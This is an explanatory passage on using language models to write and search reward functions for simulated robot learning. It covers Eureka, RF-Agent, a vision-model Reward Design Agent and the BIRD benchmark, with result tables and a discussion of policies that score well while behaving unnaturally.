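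Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Twenty used a pair of robot hands, for example to unscrew a bottle cap. Every task came with a success score and a reward function written by the researchers who designed it. For each task, Eureka ran five searches of five rounds each, and GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions per round, for a total of 400.

Eureka's best reward matched or beat the expert's on 24 of the 29 tasks (83%), and the average improvement was 52%. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which favoured the experts, but Eureka had the advantage that its search chose among hundreds of rewards using the same score that decided the comparison.

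Some expertise went into the instructions, which told GPT-4 to start again if success stayed near zero, to rescale or drop a term whose value hardly changed, and to shrink a term that was much larger than the others. This advice applies to any task, so an expert has to write it only once. When GPT-4 received only the success score, without feedback on the separate terms, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

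Ma and colleagues also started some searches from the expert's reward. The resulting rewards beat both the expert's reward and those from an ordinary Eureka search on every task they tried, even where the expert's reward was poor. The researchers suggest that people usually know which quantities matter, which is largely common sense, but are less good at turning them into a reward. The hunger-and-thirst experiment is consistent with this, since its participants understood the task and still chose the wrong numbers.

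Eureka's best-known result is a simulated hand that spins a pen. GPT-4 wrote a reward for turning the pen to a target orientation. The researchers chose the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin, and decided to train the hand on random targets first and then on that sequence. With only one of these two stages, the hand never completed a spin.

### Searching through more of the history

Eureka continues from the best reward of each round and discards the rest. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps every reward in a tree and chooses which one to revise next with Monte Carlo tree search, the method DeepCube used to choose turns of the cube. It also prompts the language model for different kinds of revision, such as changing the weights, borrowing terms from other successful rewards or writing a reward unlike any in the tree.

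They tested this on 17 tasks. For seven of them, they report scores on a scale where training on the success score alone gets 0 and the expert's reward gets 1. Each method could try 80 rewards per task. The last column is recalculated from their results without one task, opening a cabinet:

| Method and language model | All seven tasks | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, GPT-4o mini | 0.63 | 0.83 |
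| RF-Agent, GPT-4o mini | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| Eureka, GPT-4o | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o | 2.68 | 1.34 |

The cabinet task distorts the averages because the expert's reward barely worked there, so RF-Agent's success rate of 79% counts as more than ten times the expert's result. Without that task, RF-Agent leads Eureka by 0.42 with the weaker language model and 0.15 with the stronger one. Better search seems to matter less when the model already writes better rewards. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs many training runs. On ten harder two-handed tasks, they allowed 512 rewards per task.

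### A model that watches the robot

A success score doesn't reflect how the robot succeeded. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) instead select rewards with a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. The model splits the instruction into subtasks, views recorded frames of each trained policy, and gives every subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 with an explanation. The reward with the highest average score goes into the next round.

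In one task, a humanoid robot had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. In an early round, it moved the package there by leaning its torso against it. The model gave 0.5 to the subtask of placing both hands on the box, then changed the reward so that moving the box counted only in proportion to the contact made by the weaker hand. If the two hands have contact scores of 0.8 and 0.1, the robot now gets 10% of the reward for moving the box, whereas using their average would have given it 45%. Over five rounds, the rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka's robot, which threw the package.

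These are the averages over 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm:

| Reward | Followed the instruction | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Expert's dense reward | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |

On four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent scored 0.70 for following the instruction and Eureka scored 0.47, although Eureka succeeded slightly more often. Lee and colleagues describe better alignment with the instruction, rather than more success, as their main contribution. However, the instruction-following scores came from GPT-4.1, which may overlook the same problems as GPT-5, the OpenAI model that wrote and selected the rewards, because OpenAI made both.

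GPT-5 also still had a success check, which it could read in the simulator's code, and its instructions asked for a large bonus for success. In the first reward for the package task, success earned 8, while all the other terms together could earn at most 1.1 per step.

Model-written rewards can also fail in familiar ways. A robot arm trained to plug in a charger learned to hover in front of the socket because the reward for getting closer hardly increased over the last centimetre. The vision model detected this, and the revised reward included a term that rises sharply near the socket.

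### Thirty design choices, four clear improvements

Each new method came with evidence that it beat earlier ones, but the teams used different language models, tasks and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that puts 14 published methods into one program. The researchers compared six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and every search trained 40 policies, except with one method, which trained only four.

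REvolve, which keeps several groups of reward functions and combines the good ones, did best overall. None of the other five methods consistently beat the rest, so RF-Agent's advantage over Eureka largely disappeared.

The researchers then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in up to three of the methods, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- judging each policy at the point in training where it earned the most reward, instead of at the end
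- summarising the feedback for the language model
- using task success to score the candidates
- showing the language model the last four turns of the conversation

Advice on reward engineering, the simulator's source code and feedback on separate terms had no clear benefit, although Eureka relied on all three. Newer models may need less help, but this is a guess because BIRD didn't vary the model. One of the four successes could also be due to luck, since with 95% confidence intervals, an average of about 0.75 choices would look clearly helpful even if none of the 30 had any effect.

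Starting from the Reward Design Agent, the researchers tried 24 configurations on four tasks and arrived at ERA-U, a method that combines simple choices. ERA-S is the same method, except that it selects rewards by the benchmark's own measure instead of a vision model's rating. ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, and the order held when the tasks used in development were excluded. ERA-U therefore beat all the published methods, including those with access to a success score.

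Two further results suggest that current models rarely write a senseless reward for these tasks. During part of the search, a program checked whether each reward scored an expert demonstration above random behaviour, and it rejected none of about 600. The researchers also measured each reward's distance from the benchmark's own, ignoring potential-based hints. This distance is 0 for rewards with the same best policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On the tabletop tasks, it averaged about 0.2 for three methods and 0.3 for a fourth, and further rounds did not reduce it. Rewards closer to the benchmark's did not produce better policies, so the search was finding other rewards that worked rather than rediscovering the expert's.

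### High scores for strange behaviour

A search can only select for what its score measures. To see what the scores had selected, two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies. They rated how fully the robot had completed its task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked. This table shows how closely the completion ratings followed the benchmark's score, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation:

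| Tasks | Clips | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm handling objects) | 79 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (a robot caring for a patient) | 70 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.26 |

Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Some of the humanoids flailed wildly. In Assistax, a robot meant to scratch a simulated patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kN of force. That is about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

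The study is very small, and both raters knew its purpose. They both rated only 24 of the clips for completion and 17 for naturalness. They agreed well on completion (0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54). The 95% interval for the Assistax correlation runs from 0 to 0.76, and all nine unnatural humanoids come from two tasks.

Besides the ratings, further evidence against the humanoid rewards comes from two humanoids that the researchers programmed themselves. One hopped facing backwards and the other rocked in place, yet both earned about as much of the benchmark's reward as the trained policies. Human experts had written that reward, and most of the methods used it to choose among candidate reward functions. This is a form of reward hacking in which the search over reward functions, rather than the policy, exploits a flaw in the measure used to judge the candidates.

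Replacing the measure with a vision model brings other problems. On the highest-scoring clips, the vision model's ratings differed from the benchmark's by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people's ratings. The model was therefore least accurate on good policies, which later rounds have to distinguish from very good ones. It also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and this was noticed only when people looked at the clips. Forces and speeds are hard to see from any angle. ERA-U's judge receives some of the simulator's numbers along with the pictures, which should help.

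A person can also supply the missing judgement in words. Ma and colleagues had someone describe in everyday language what was wrong with a humanoid's running, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The new policy ran a little slower than the one from Eureka's automatic search, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it.

### What people still have to supply

The language model writes the reward code and does most of the tuning. It also supplies everyday knowledge about progress, such as that a hand has to reach an object before lifting it. Someone still has to provide a simulator, an accurate description of the task and, for most methods, a success score they trust.

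Descriptions can be wrong. Eureka's DoorCloseInward task, for example, is officially described as requiring "a closed door to be opened". Its success check appears to require a closed door, so a search guided by that check could recover from the mistake, but a vision model that judged the robot by the description would reward the wrong behaviour. The BIRD researchers also found inaccurate descriptions.

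The training runs also take a lot of computation. A full search with the Reward Design Agent takes Lee and colleagues 20 to 40 GPU hours for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid one. A physical robot could hardly train dozens of policies from scratch to compare rewards, so the search needs a good simulator.

### When only the end can be scored

Someone who can recognise a finished task can write the success check that Eureka needs. On the tabletop tasks, using the check to search for a dense reward worked far better than training on the check directly, and nobody had to write a dense reward for each task.

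On those tasks, however, what counts as progress is fairly obvious. The search also works only if some of the policies succeed. If every candidate scores zero, the success score gives no basis for choosing which reward to keep, just as a language model learns nothing from a group of eight wrong answers. Trying more candidates makes a success more likely, but each one requires a full training run.

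None of these studies tried the Rubik's Cube. A language model might well start with rewards for correct pieces or completed layers, and policies trained on those rewards would probably all fail on thoroughly scrambled cubes. A vision model that compared the failures by appearance would make the novice's mistake of ranking the neater cube higher. A language model trained on the research could suggest starting with lightly scrambled cubes instead, but Eureka's search can change only the reward, not the training states.

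Some newer methods search over more than the reward function. DrEureka, one of the 14 in BIRD, also has the language model choose the range of physical conditions in which a robot trains. Letting the model choose the starting states would be a natural next step, and for the cube this would probably help more than a better reward.
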